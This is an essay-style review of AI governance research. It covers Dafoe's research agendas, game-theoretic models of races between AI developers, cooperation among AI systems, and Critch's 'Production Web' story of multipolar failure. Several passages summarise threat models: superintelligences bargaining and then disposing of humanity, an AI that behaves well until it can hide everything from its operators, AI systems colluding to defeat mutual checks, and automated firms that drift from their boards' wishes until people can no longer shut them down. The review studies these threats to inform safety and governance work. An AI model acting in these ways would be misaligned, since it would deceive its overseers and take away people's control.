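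In both of the scenario's endings, the AI built by the American company OpenBrain negotiates with its Chinese counterpart, so OpenBrain does not simply defeat everyone else. In one, the two AIs strike a bargain and later get rid of humanity. In the other, OpenBrain slows down to make its AI safer, and that AI then negotiates from a position of strength.

The first ending challenges the hopes for a world with several superintelligences in the draft on the polarity problem. In this ending, humans lose power because two superintelligences would rather deal with each other than compete for human support. A story can't show that this is likely, but it does show that the outcome for people depends on more than the number of superintelligences. Much depends on whether any of them has a reason to protect people from the others. Two systems that negotiate repeatedly also meet several of Drexler's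 conditions for collusion.

The draft's argument about safety is a judgement about which outcome would be better, so someone could accept it and still expect a single winner. Whether one developer wins depends on how far the followers lag behind the leader and how fast takeoff is. Someone who expects a single winner but thinks that outcome is worse would have reason to try to keep the lag short, either by spreading the leader's methods or by slowing the leader down. Spreading the methods gives more people dangerous abilities and, in a race like the one Armstrong and colleagues modelled, can lead every developer to take less care. Slowing the leader avoids these problems only if the followers don't use the time to overtake it.

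## The governance research agendas of 2018 and 2020

While Christiano and his critics argued about takeoff, Allan Dafoe was drawing up a list of questions for people who wanted to study AI governance. Dafoe, a political scientist who had worked on the causes of war at Yale, directed the Centre for the Governance of AI, a group of about a dozen people at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. His research agenda, *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), came out on 27 August 2018, six months after Christiano's essay. He dated the first draft July 2017, seven months before it. (He used the same main title for an essay in 2020 and for a handbook chapter that he wrote in 2022.)

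The published agenda cites Christiano's essay and other work from 2018, so Dafoe evidently revised the draft. Its date therefore doesn't show which questions he had been asking all along. His talks from the period are more useful for that.

### Dafoe's talks before the slow-takeoff essay

Dafoe opened his talk at a 2017 conference in Boston for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, by discussing war. Most wars are small, but the two world wars account for most of the deaths, so he thought people who wanted to reduce the harm should study the rare, enormous ones. He applied the same reasoning to AI. In a survey he helped run, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. He wanted to bring the actual risk as close to zero as possible.

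He then described a conjecture, which he found plausible, that developers can quite easily make a superintelligent system do what they want if they have time to test the finished system, but that it is almost impossible if they don't. Competition matters because whether they have time depends on how close their rivals are. Dafoe quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, on the danger of a race in which developers cut corners on safety, and added that countries were racing as well as companies. Later in the talk he discussed what voting rules to use in the organisation that decides how to test and deploy superintelligence. In the talk, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, having many racers was compatible with having one winner.

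The slides for another talk, *Governing the AI Revolution* (Dafoe), are undated, but their newest sources are from 2017. The slides list many of the subjects that later appeared in the agenda.

| Subject | Boston talk, 2017 | Undated slides | Agenda, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden progress | A warning not to be caught off guard | The first research topic | The first numbered section, with arguments on both sides |
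| Races | Races between companies and between countries | Ways to reduce a race | One section on races and another on avoiding or ending them |
| Agreements | Principles that different communities might accept | Verification, treaties and an international body | Conditions for agreement and four kinds of institution |
| Control of the result | Voting rules for whoever has superintelligence | "Unipolar versus multipolar outcomes" | A winning coalition, a world hegemon or a cooperating multipolar world |

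Dafoe was therefore very probably studying races and agreements before Christiano published his essay. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he also described an agenda "in the works" with the same three parts as the published one: the technology, the politics around it, and the institutions people would build if they could cooperate. The interview appeared in May 2018, after Christiano's essay, so it is weaker evidence of the order of events.

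Dafoe's early reasons for expecting competition came from markets and international politics. In Boston, he pointed out that five or six of the ten most valuable companies were AI companies, that China was building a national champion, and that countries such as France and Saudi Arabia would want a share of the business. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he added that AI services cost little to copy, and that customers supply data that improves the service and so attracts more customers.

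These are reasons to expect a few very large companies, but not to expect those companies to be similar in strength. Google, Facebook and Amazon, the examples he gave, each dominated a different market.

### The agenda's question about sudden progress

In the published agenda, Dafoe first asks how rapid and general advances in AI will be. He starts there because some people expect a sudden improvement across a broad range of tasks. If they are right, he says, much of his proposed work "on sequences and kinds of AI" would be unproductive, since most of the important abilities would arrive at the same time.

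This concession applies to only some of the research. A sudden jump would make it pointless to ask, for instance, whether AI that gives wise advice will come before AI that can win a war with one cyberattack. Research on races, treaties and constitutions would still have a purpose, and might even become more urgent, because there would be no time to do it once the jump had begun.

Dafoe lists several ways in which progress could be sudden. Many tasks may depend on one common ability, as when deep learning improved image recognition, translation and game playing. AI may become good at AI research, or investment may rise steeply. Developers may also have plenty of everything they need except one input. He illustrates this with a formula in which the scarcest of three inputs limits progress:

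progress = min(X, Y, Z)

Suppose progress depends on algorithms, computing power and data, and is limited by whichever is lowest. If computing power and data are at 100 but algorithms are at 1, progress is at 1. A discovery that raises algorithms to 100 also raises progress to 100, but better algorithms then add nothing more until computing power and data rise too. An unused stock of an input, such as the computing power and data in this example, is called an overhang. OpenAI's jump in early 2026 would be a small real example if the company had been leaving research and computing power unused.

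How many developers benefit from such a jump depends on who can get the missing input, which could be a public dataset that helps all of them at once or a secret algorithm that helps only its owner. In one of Dafoe's examples, an aggressive group seizes large numbers of poorly protected computers, which would also favour a single developer. He also notes that the hardware used to train a system may be able to run thousands of copies of it afterwards, so the first developer to train one could immediately deploy it on a very large scale.

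Dafoe allows for this difference by asking whether progress will be rapid and broad "(and local?)", with local meaning concentrated in one place. He cites Yudkowsky, Bostrom and MIRI for the idea of rapid general progress, and Hanson, Christiano, AI Impacts and Grace among those who doubt that it will be local. In the doubters' favour, he observes that progress in AI and other technologies tends to be gradual, piecemeal, uneven and spread over many places.

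Dafoe infers from this that some transformative abilities will probably arrive far ahead of others, but he does not infer that several organisations will have equally good systems. Drexler's work comes up elsewhere in the agenda, in a list of safety techniques, where Dafoe mentions building AI services instead of general agents to limit what a system can do. So in 2018 he used both slow takeoff and AI services for purposes that have little to do with the number of developers.

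### Which questions need several developers

Dafoe did not sort his questions by how many developers they assume, but it is possible to do so.

| What has to be true | Questions in the agenda |
|---|---|
| Several developers are of comparable strength, or soon will be | What agreement would both sides keep? Can they check on each other without giving away secrets? Could a cooperating multipolar world prevent disaster? |
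| Several developers are racing, however far apart they are | How much will they neglect safety? Can the leader keep its lead by closing its research? How could a follower catch up? |
| One developer or coalition can dominate the rest | Could one side form a winning coalition? Could it prevent others from building world-destroying technology? What should a world hegemon be like? |
| Nothing in particular about the number of developers | How will AI affect jobs, inequality, surveillance and public opinion? |

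Agreements about restraint belong in the top row because a developer has little reason to make concessions in return for the restraint of a rival that could not catch up anyway. A leader can still have reason to seek an agreement before its rival catches up, as the United States did when it proposed the Baruch plan while it was the only country with the atomic bomb. The leader only needs to expect that its lead will end, or to face a rival that is dangerous in some other way, such as a country with poor AI and many nuclear weapons.

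Dafoe thought an agreement was more likely when both sides see great danger in failing to reach one, trust each other, know what counts as compliance and can easily check it. He thought it would also help if a betrayal would do limited harm and neither side would gain much by cheating. He considered AI unpromising in several of these respects, because compliance is hard to define and observe, and a side that cheated might quickly gain a great deal. But both sides might come to fear an unrestricted race, and in 2018 he considered relations between China and the West fairly cooperative by the standards of earlier arms races.

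He describes four outside institutions that could help, from weakest to strongest. The first is an agency that sets safety standards, which he considered feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. The second would also check compliance and authorise countries to impose sanctions, on the model of the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency. The third could enforce the rules itself. The fourth would resemble the Atomic Development Authority that American officials proposed in 1946, which would have controlled the dangerous materials. For AI, this would mean a global development project with a monopoly on the strategically important work. Countries could therefore start by agreeing on common standards for many developers and later replace those developers with a single project.

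Most of Dafoe's questions about races assume only that there are several racers, and he left open how close together they should be. He called it a plausible and important proposition that a race is more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, and asked whether this holds in general. It does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, at least when all the teams know each other's capabilities. But Dafoe also cited a 2004 model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which competitors race hardest when they are far apart.

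Whether close races are more dangerous matters for policy. If they are, Dafoe writes, leading developers should arguably try to stop their capabilities from spreading. He was treating the gap between developers as something people could change, and was willing to consider widening it, so he was not simply assuming that developers would be comparable.

The expectation of a single winner also remains. In the scenario Dafoe uses to introduce the field, one leading laboratory realises that a big push could give it superhuman abilities in strategic areas within 6 to 24 months. He asks whether "one or several racers" could stabilise the world by themselves without risking catastrophe, where stabilising means preventing anybody from using world-destroying technology. This might take centralised control over AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects with the power to shut them down.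 He thinks a cooperating multipolar world may also be able to do it, and asks what arrangement would infringe least on people's freedom.

For an overview of the issues, he recommends the chapters on decisive strategic advantage and multipolar scenarios in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Five years later, the number and character of developers were still an open question. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* (2023) lists the distribution of the actors who will first deploy advanced systems among the things researchers need to find out.

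### Three perspectives on advanced AI

In September 2020 Dafoe connected views of AI to research priorities much more directly. His essay *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (Dafoe 2020) describes three perspectives that a researcher might take.

From the superintelligence perspective, the main concern is an AI agent with cognitive abilities vastly superior to those of humans. Dafoe associates this view with Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, and says it is most illuminating if takeoff is fast. Besides making the system safe, there are two further problems for governance. One is managing competition, since developers who believe the winner will take everything have a strong incentive to cut corners. The other is what he calls constitution design, or how the developer should organise control over its superintelligence and share the benefits.

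The AI ecology perspective replaces one or a few such agents with a diverse global population of AI systems. Some may resemble agents, while others are more like services or corporations. Together, or in combination with people, they may exceed what humans can otherwise do. Dafoe cites as examples Drexler's services and *The Age of Em*, Hanson's 2016 book about an economy of emulated human minds. In its scenario, machine workers displace people economically without any single takeover by a superintelligence.

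The third perspective treats AI as a general purpose technology, like steam power, electricity or computers. On this view, even fairly ordinary AI could have very large effects by making surveillance cheaper, reducing workers' share of income or making it easier to find a rival's nuclear weapons. Dafoe thought that most economists and policy analysts held a similar view. He had held this view himself for some time, having called AI a general purpose technology in the 2018 agenda and in the slides for *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe 2019).

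The perspectives don't correspond neatly to different numbers of developers. Under the superintelligence perspective, Dafoe discusses races between companies, one of which eventually wins. In the ecology perspective there are many systems, but one company could own them all, as it could in Drexler's model. Dafoe also expects general purpose AI to make markets more oligopolistic. A few companies might share such a market fairly evenly, or one might be far ahead.

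### Structural risk

Dafoe's other main point in the essay was about who is responsible when AI causes harm. People usually think of either misuse, where somebody applies AI unethically, or an accident, which the developers could in principle have foreseen or prevented. In both cases, a person or group could have averted the harm by being better motivated, more careful or more competent. Remco Zwetsloot and Dafoe had argued in a 2019 Lawfare article for adding a third category, structural risk, where harm arises from competition, incentives and institutions and no single misuser or careless developer is to blame.

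Dafoe gives the example of the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, climate change, strategic bombing and the fast-moving offensives of the Second World War. These effects would be hard to trace to one person's negligence or malice. AI could make a nuclear first strike more tempting by improving sensors and cyberweapons, and it could upset the bargains that keep countries at peace by shifting power between them. These dangers might also make other catastrophes more likely. Dafoe compares reducing these dangers to discouraging smoking, which can save more lives than spending on chemotherapy.

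Competition can also cause a structural risk that Dafoe calls value erosion. When competition is intense and safety reduces performance, competitors sacrifice some safety. Dafoe argued that the same applies to anything else people value that slows competitors down, including privacy and equality. In the long run, the companies, countries or AI systems that survive could be the ones that gave up the most of what people value.

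A reader objected that competition often improves safety, since people pay extra for safe cars and baby products. The reader thought the problem with AI was that an unsafe system also endangers people who never bought it. Dafoe replied that he meant safety for the developer and the world, in particular the aspects of safety that don't help a developer win. He agreed that harm to outsiders makes the problem much worse, but thought competitors would take excessive risks even if they endangered only themselves.

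He also explains in his reply why the distance between competitors matters. If one is far ahead, extra effort hardly changes who wins, so neither has much reason to make sacrifices to compete, but if they are level, a small sacrifice can decide the contest. Structural risk in general requires only that many people's decisions interact, but the kind that comes from competition is worst among comparable developers.

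### From perspectives to research priorities

Dafoe argues that the more someone worries about a machine agent gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially through rapid self-improvement that begins soon, the more they should concentrate on the groups most likely to build it. Those groups need the best possible safety expertise, culture and organisation. Dafoe advises someone who worries more about an ecology of systems, general purpose AI or structural risks to spread their effort widely, because both the risk and the opportunities to reduce it are spread over many scenarios. They will need help from social scientists and policymakers, because existing institutions are more likely to determine the outcome in these scenarios.

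Here a belief about takeoff does affect what researchers should do. But going from many AI systems to many institutions requires assuming that the important decisions will also be made in many places. If one company ran all the AI systems, its leaders would make most of those decisions, and researchers might do best to concentrate on them. The broader work would still have some use if takeoff were fast. Dafoe notes that someone mainly concerned about superintelligence still needs to understand the economy and international politics of the world in which it will appear.

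He recommended "a broad and diverse portfolio" for the field, because all three perspectives seemed valuable to him and nobody knew which dangers would matter most. He wanted the community to be closely connected to computer science, social science and policymaking, like a metropolis rather than an isolated island.

Uncertainty about which perspective matters justifies a mixed portfolio only if additional researchers on a subject become less useful. If each were as useful as the last, the best policy would be to put everyone on the most promising subject. Suppose instead that researchers on the same subject get in each other's way, so that n of them do √n units of useful work, and that one perspective has a 50% chance of being the one that matters while two others have 25% each. Putting twelve researchers on the most likely perspective produces an expected 1.73 units of useful work. Putting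 eight on it and two on each of the others produces 2.12 units, about 22% more. A small field in which almost every subject lacks researchers therefore has good reason to spread out.

A reader of the essay wondered why people who advise a secret government project to build superintelligence and people who study AI's effect on inequality should belong to the same field. Another reader answered that nobody yet knew which problems were most pressing, and that researchers could specialise later. Dafoe admitted that breadth makes it harder to set priorities, because a researcher can no longer dismiss most subjects from the start.

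Dafoe also estimated that about 80% of the value of research came from things other than its written answers, such as training experts, giving them credibility and connecting them with people in power. For example, he thought that any detailed plan for the international control of AI written many years in advance was almost certain to fail, because too much depends on particular people and events. The attempt to control nuclear weapons in 1945 and 1946 depended on spies, on disputes over eastern Europe and on the personalities of Truman, Stalin and Baruch. But people who had tried to write a plan would be better prepared when somebody needed one. This is a reason to study agreements between several developers even for someone who isn't confident that there will be several.

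### Garfinkel's doubts about a sudden jump

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in the same Oxford group, whom Dafoe thanks in both the agenda and the essay, examined the older arguments more critically. In a 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, he accepted that AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but said this did not show that people could usefully influence the outcome in advance. Someone in the eighteenth century who foresaw the importance of steam power might have had no way to influence its long-term effects. He also thought that the classic arguments about dangerous AI depended heavily on a sudden jump in ability, and that few people had worked out in detail what the danger would be without one.

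Garfinkel went further in a 2020 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He discussed what he called the "brain in a box" scenario, in which the world has fairly limited AI until one system with broad human-level intelligence appears and quickly goes far beyond that level. He expected more gradual progress, with people meeting milder versions of the problems first and having a chance to correct them. He also pointed out that developers shape a system's abilities and goals together, so they would probably notice bad goals before the system became overwhelmingly capable. He still wanted more people to work on the risks.

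Small failures are only useful as warnings if they come before the large ones. Dafoe identified this assumption in 2018, in a footnote to the view that accidents will lead customers, courts and regulators to demand safer AI. That view holds only if recoverable accidents are likely enough to happen before an unrecoverable one. In Yudkowsky's 2021 example, an AI behaves well until it can hide everything from its operators, so no warning comes. People might also ignore a warning because a competitor is close behind.

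Garfinkel's argument weakens the case for a sudden jump more than the case for a single winner, since gradual progress could still produce one in the ways Kokotajlo described. But if Garfinkel is right, there will be more time to write rules and more failures to learn from.

### The handbook chapter of 2022

Dafoe wrote his next overview, *AI Governance*, in May 2022 as the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues. He drops the superintelligence and ecology perspectives, keeps the perspective of AI as a general purpose technology, and adds two narrower ones, AI as an information technology and AI as an intelligence technology. He still cites Hanson's book, as an example of value erosion, but not Drexler's report or Christiano's essay on takeoff. He does cite forum posts by Cotra and Christiano, so he did not leave those works out to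 avoid informal sources.

Dafoe's discussion of information technology is more relevant to comparable developers than anything in the 2018 agenda. Training a model often costs orders of magnitude more than running a copy of it, which favours a few large companies. But information is hard to keep secret. Dafoe observes that knowing that something is possible, or roughly how it works, can greatly speed up a competitor, and that an employee can sometimes easily carry secrets out of a company. Together, these effects could leave a small number of developers who stay close to one another. Dafoe does not draw that conclusion, and uses the effects to explain why incomes may become more unequal while consumption becomes more equal.

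Races remain central, now mainly between great powers. Dafoe estimates how much risk two rivals might accept by comparing them to bidders in an auction where even the loser pays. In the simplest version, each bidder privately values the prize at a random amount v between 0 and 1, and does best by bidding v²/2. The average bid is 1/6 and the average value is 1/2, so each bidder gives up a third of what the prize is worth on average. If a leader thinks winning the AI race would improve on the present by as much as a nuclear war would worsen it, by this reasoning the leader should be willing to accept up to a 33% risk of nuclear war.

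This calculation assumes comparable competitors, since both bidders start from equal positions. A large, known lead would probably reduce the bidding, because the weaker side would have less to gain from it. Dafoe thinks a real race could be much worse than in the model, because leaders may be overconfident, misjudge each other's precautions or care about winning for its own sake.

He also explains why two AI powers might not reach the kind of stability that nuclear powers did. Once a country can reliably retaliate after an attack, another warhead adds little to its security. China, for example, kept fewer than 300 for nearly six decades. But advances in AI may keep bringing large strategic advantages, so evenly matched rivals would still have reason to race. Drawing on work with the historian Waqar Zaidi, he adds that AI is more widely spread around the world than nuclear technology was,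 more useful to civilians and harder to inspect.

The remedies are much the same as in 2018: norms, treaties and outside bodies that set standards, check compliance and perhaps impose sanctions. The winning coalition and the candidate for world hegemon no longer appear, and Dafoe mentions using force to end a race only to warn that it could be as risky as the race itself. He is also less hopeful about China. In 2018 he saw a fairly cooperative relationship, but he now writes that China has effectively banned most Western AI services and that the American government is trying to keep China from getting advanced chipmaking equipment.

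Dafoe ends with the early campaigners for international control of nuclear weapons, who warned that humanity had to choose between one world and none. Their predictions of nuclear apocalypse were wrong, but he thinks they may have been right that increasingly powerful technology and great-power competition cannot coexist forever. He says strong global institutions may ultimately be necessary, but acknowledges that too much centralisation could lead to global totalitarianism.

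## Research on cooperation among many developers and many AI systems

Most of the agreements Dafoe discussed were between governments. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, looked at what rival companies might agree on. They asked why AI companies might take less care over safety than the companies themselves would like, and what could change that.

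In most industries, customers, courts and regulators give companies reasons to make safe products. Askell and colleagues thought these reasons were weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and regulators and even its developers may not do much better. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, and a company can't fully pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. Competition adds to the problem, because a company that spends an extra month on testing gives its rivals a month to get ahead. Drug companies also profit from being first, yet they don't generally compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that regulation, lawsuits and lost sales make safety failures expensive for them.

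### A game between two companies

Askell and colleagues describe the problem as a game in which each company either takes care or cuts corners. They present the game in general form, and the numbers below are added to make it easier to follow. Suppose companies A and B are developing similar systems. Each cell shows A's payoff first, then B's, on an arbitrary scale.

| | B takes care | B cuts corners |
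|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A cuts corners | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both companies would rather take care and get 3 each than cut corners and get 1 each. But A gets 1 more by cutting corners whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B takes care, and 1 instead of 0 if B cuts corners. The same is true for B, so both cut corners and get 1.

Let p be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will take care. A does better by taking care if

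p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here a is A's payoff if both take care, b if only A does, c if only B does, and d if neither does. Askell and colleagues use this condition to derive five factors that make care more likely: more trust in the other company, a better result when both take care, a smaller loss for a company that takes care alone, a smaller gain for one that cuts corners alone, and a worse result when both cut corners.

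With the payoffs in the table, the left side is 3p and the right side is 1 + 3p, so A cuts corners even if it trusts B completely. Trust matters only if the payoffs change. Suppose the companies share their safety research, and each gains 2 more if both take care. The left side becomes 5p and the right side stays the same, so A takes care if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so.

Monitoring can work even without trust. Suppose that getting caught cutting corners costs a company 4, in fines or lost customers. If inspectors catch more than a quarter of offenders, the expected cost is more than 1, and A takes care whatever it thinks of B. Weaker monitoring still helps when there are shared benefits. If inspectors catch only one offender in eight, A takes care as long as it thinks B is at least 25% likely to do the same.

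Monitoring also lets companies respond to each other's past choices if they face the same decision repeatedly. Suppose each company takes care until it sees the other cut corners, then cuts corners in every later round. With the original payoffs, a company that cuts corners first gains 1 in that round but loses 2 in every later one. Taking care is therefore the better choice as long as the chance of another round is always more than one in three.

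Askell and colleagues point out that very rapid AI progress would make the race more like a single round, even if the progress was continuous. They cite Christiano's essay for the case against a sudden jump, but do not use it to argue that several companies will stay level. They observe that one company might gain a decisive advantage through rapid but continuous progress, and Kokotajlo argued this at length a month later.

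They assume that there are several companies. They say they are analysing pessimistic scenarios rather than making predictions, and that their analysis applies to a continuing race if being first brings at least a moderate advantage and nobody has an entrenched lead yet. They also cite economic research finding that endless research races tend to collapse into monopolies, which is a reason to doubt that there will be several companies for long.

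The companies also have to be fairly close in progress, since one that is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead. Askell and colleagues say that close front-runners probably make cooperation harder, as in the 2013 race model. They mention OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. Keeping that promise would end a close race by turning two competitors into one project.

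The paper acknowledges that the real problem is more complicated than the game. Companies can take more or less care, may neglect safety without meaning to, and may be unable to tell whether a rival has kept an agreement. The paper recommends correcting mistaken beliefs about the risks and about rivals' interests, doing safety research together, opening more of AI development to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet higher standards. None of these steps requires companies to stop competing on product quality.

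### One or many people, one or many AI systems

In this game, the two companies make all the decisions, and their AI systems are just products. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examine how technical research could reduce the risk of human extinction, and they also consider what happens when AI systems deal with one another. They treat the use of AI as delegation, and classify it by how many people delegate and how many systems they delegate to.

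| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| One person or institution | Someone gives instructions to an assistant | A company runs a fleet of delivery robots |
| Several people or institutions | A committee oversees one powerful system | Rival companies' systems negotiate with each other |

A company or government counts as one if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it like a single person.

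Most technical work on catastrophic risk from AI had been about one person and one system. Critch and Krueger suggested that this was because the case is simpler to think about and because it is still hard to make AI do what even one person wants. But they expected that powerful AI would soon involve more people or more systems, a claim they call the multiplicity thesis. Outsiders would want a share of control over any powerful system, and its creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators could also make money by selling copies, and rival research groups would try to reproduce what it could do.

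Critch and Krueger argue that there will be many actors, whereas Askell and colleagues assume it. Their argument depends on incentives and doesn't require a slow takeoff. But of the four pressures they describe, only imitation by rivals clearly creates another developer. Selling copies creates more systems from the same developer, and the other two give more people a say over a system that already exists. Rivals may also want to reproduce a system long before they can. Critch and Krueger expect the incentives to exist "soon" after someone learns to delegate effectively to a powerful system, but they don't estimate how long imitation would take. In a fast enough takeoff, a lag of a few months could be decisive.

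A hypothetical example with two research groups illustrates the danger when many developers build many AI systems. Group A runs a powerful AI system that manages machine learning projects online but lacks one important ability. Group B publishes an algorithm that provides this ability. Group A's system finds the algorithm and becomes too powerful for anyone to stop. Each group may have behaved sensibly by its own standards, and neither built the dangerous system alone.

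Critch and Krueger considered whether people could deal with such problems when they arose, without technical preparation. As evidence that they could, Critch and Krueger cited the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which countries agreed to only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. As evidence against, they cited the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, to which competing automated traders contributed, and the generals of the First World War, who had not learned to fight with the weapons they had. They did not try to decide which examples were the better guide to AI, but thought it wise to prepare anyway, while society was stable enough to do the research.

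Some of the proposed research would change the payoffs in a race. If one institute is worried about the risks another might take, each could give the other some control over how it uses its AI. In the simplest version, a program runs only after people from both institutes have entered a password. Another proposal is to work out how much computing power, data and other resources a group would need to build AI that nobody could stop, so that outsiders would know which groups to inspect.

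Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020) gave ten research areas scores out of 10 for helpfulness and neglect, which he called entirely subjective. Preference learning, which teaches a system what a person wants, got 1 for both. Accountability in machine learning, which he classed as many-to-many (involving many people and many AI systems), got 8 for helpfulness and 7 for neglect. He thought companies would pay for much of the one-to-one work, which involves one person and one system, because it helps them sell products. But the scores didn't always rise with the number of people and systems. Interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, also got 8 for helpfulness, although he classed it as one-to-one. Training several AI agents together got only 2 for helpfulness, because he expected it mostly to help companies deploy fleets of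 fast machines.

Critch also argued that scale matters, because to be just 55% sure that a million uses of AI will all avoid disaster, people would need to be about 99.99994% sure of each use. This calculation treats the uses as independent, and it applies just as much if they all involve one company's system. In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), he named side effects of competition among many AI systems and their owners as the most likely source of existential risk.

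### Cooperative AI

Dafoe had meanwhile been working with researchers at DeepMind on how AI could help people and machines cooperate. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, set out a research programme that they had first drafted in August 2019. They organised it around four things that make cooperation easier, and illustrated each with self-driving cars:

- Understanding. A car has to guess whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it.
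- Communication. A car that sees debris on the road needs to warn the cars behind, including those of other makes.
- Commitment. One car may let another cross into its lane only if the other can promise not to stay there.
- Institutions. A city might charge drivers for using busy roads, so that they all arrive sooner.

The same four apply to countries preparing for a pandemic, which have to judge what share of the cost is fair, report outbreaks honestly, keep their promises in a crisis and set up bodies to coordinate the response. They also apply to the two AI companies in the game, where inspectors are an institution that makes a commitment to be careful more believable.

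Dafoe and colleagues thought AI research had paid too much attention to games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and players have nothing to gain by cooperating. In their citation analysis, around 10–15% of machine learning papers' references to multi-agent work were to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers. Yet pure conflict is rare even among simple games. If two players have two choices each and rank the four possible results, there are 144 distinct games, and the great majority contain some common interest.

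Dafoe and colleagues distinguish research on cooperation from alignment, which tries to make a system do what its user wants. They call alignment a "vertical" problem because the user's wishes take priority over the machine's. Cooperation is mainly "horizontal" because several people have wishes that count. They assume, uncontroversially, that there are several such people, but they don't need to assume that there are several AI developers. Two drivers can want the same parking space even if one company made both cars, so most of this research would still be useful if a single company made all the world's AI.

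The paper also discusses the dangers of better cooperation. A group that cooperates well can use that ability to exclude or coerce outsiders, and the skills needed to make a believable promise are close to those needed to make a believable threat. Drexler's plan of having AI systems check each other would work less well if those systems became good at colluding.

### Competing firms without a winner

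In 2021 Critch described in more detail how competition could end badly for everyone. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells several versions of a story in which humanity dies out although no person or AI system ever takes over the world. The main version, the "Production Web", goes like this:

1. Researchers publish a new algorithm that combines language and planning. Competing technology companies use it to make software that helps managers run their businesses.
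2. Managers find that the software can do most of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all of them adopt it.
3. The most automated companies make deals faster than the rest and increasingly trade with one another. Between them they cover materials, construction, energy and manufacturing, and eventually they need nothing from companies outside the group.
4. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced almost all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
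5. Goods become very cheap. The companies pay each other in digital currencies that governments can't easily follow, and because customers are doing well, nobody can show a court that the companies are causing harm.
6. Even the companies' boards can no longer tell whether the machines are serving people or just keeping them happy. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down.
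7. The companies go on expanding and use up or destroy things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't matter much who is in front. Similarly, his story ends the same way if he changes the order in which the companies automate their managers and engineers, or has the banks automate too, because competition keeps the process going whichever company takes the next step. He therefore thought that making one system safe, or shutting down one company, might not be enough.

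The speed of takeoff doesn't change Critch's point either. In a faster version of his scenario, automated organisations that trade in a digital currency go from their first deals to covering the Earth with factories in little more than a year. Critch assumes many competitors in both versions. He suggests that factories which build more factories are more likely to appear when there are many powers, because competition favours whoever produces fastest, but he doesn't argue that there will be many powers.

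The story also develops a scenario from ARCHES, in which automated companies build an economy that doesn't need people, and people lose the influence that comes from having something to trade. A later reviewer of the post said that Drexler had already had its main insight, but that his report was "completely unreadable and so no one cared". The reviewer's main criticism was that Critch assumes companies quickly adopt whatever is most efficient. Large companies can remain inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation.

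### Whether aligned AI would prevent it

Christiano raised a more basic objection in the discussion under the post. He argued that a company whose AI did what its shareholders wanted would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as much as it could. But it would then use the proceeds to benefit its shareholders, and he said Critch had not explained why it would stop doing so. If food or oxygen ran short, the AI would put as much effort into securing them as into building factories. If the board was worried, the AI would explain to its members what was happening. Christiano concluded that the machines in the story had failed to do what their owners wanted. If so, the remedy would be to align each system better with its user, which Critch had said was not enough.

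Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees, and that competition could gradually reduce it. He imagined an automated chief executive that regularly checks its plans with the board. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to hold fewer of them. The system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Each company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Christiano considers it a clear case of misalignment when a system keeps its owners content from day to day while drifting away from what they really want.

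Some of this dispute is about the word, but there is also a practical disagreement. In the game between A and B, an AI adviser that cares only about its own company's payoff would tell that company to cut corners, because perfect obedience doesn't change the payoffs. Several people in the discussion thought good advisers would point out that both companies were heading for a bad result and negotiate a deal to avoid it. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, suggested that people could ask aligned AI to design systems that cooperate better. These commenters have a good case if AI makes deals easier to write and check, but if it mainly makes each company faster, the boards in Critch's story may have little time to negotiate.

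Christiano also doubted that companies that cared only about growth would quickly outcompete the rest. He estimated that if you saved 95% of your income while everyone else saved 99%, because you spent more on human needs, your share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income saved, the loss is about 31%. Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run. He was more worried that small early advantages would add up, because careful groups would have to copy the methods of their less careful rivals to keep pace.

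Carl Shulman, one of the three people behind the 2013 race model, thought governments would step in. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced about two fifths of the world's output, so these few powers could force everyone else to slow down. If their AI advisers were honest, their leaders would learn in time that they were about to die and would have strong reason to make a deal. Shulman's argument depends on concentrated power, and he said the situation could change if AI let small companies and countries match the great powers. On his view, Critch's scenario is much easier to prevent with a few strong competitors than with many weak ones.

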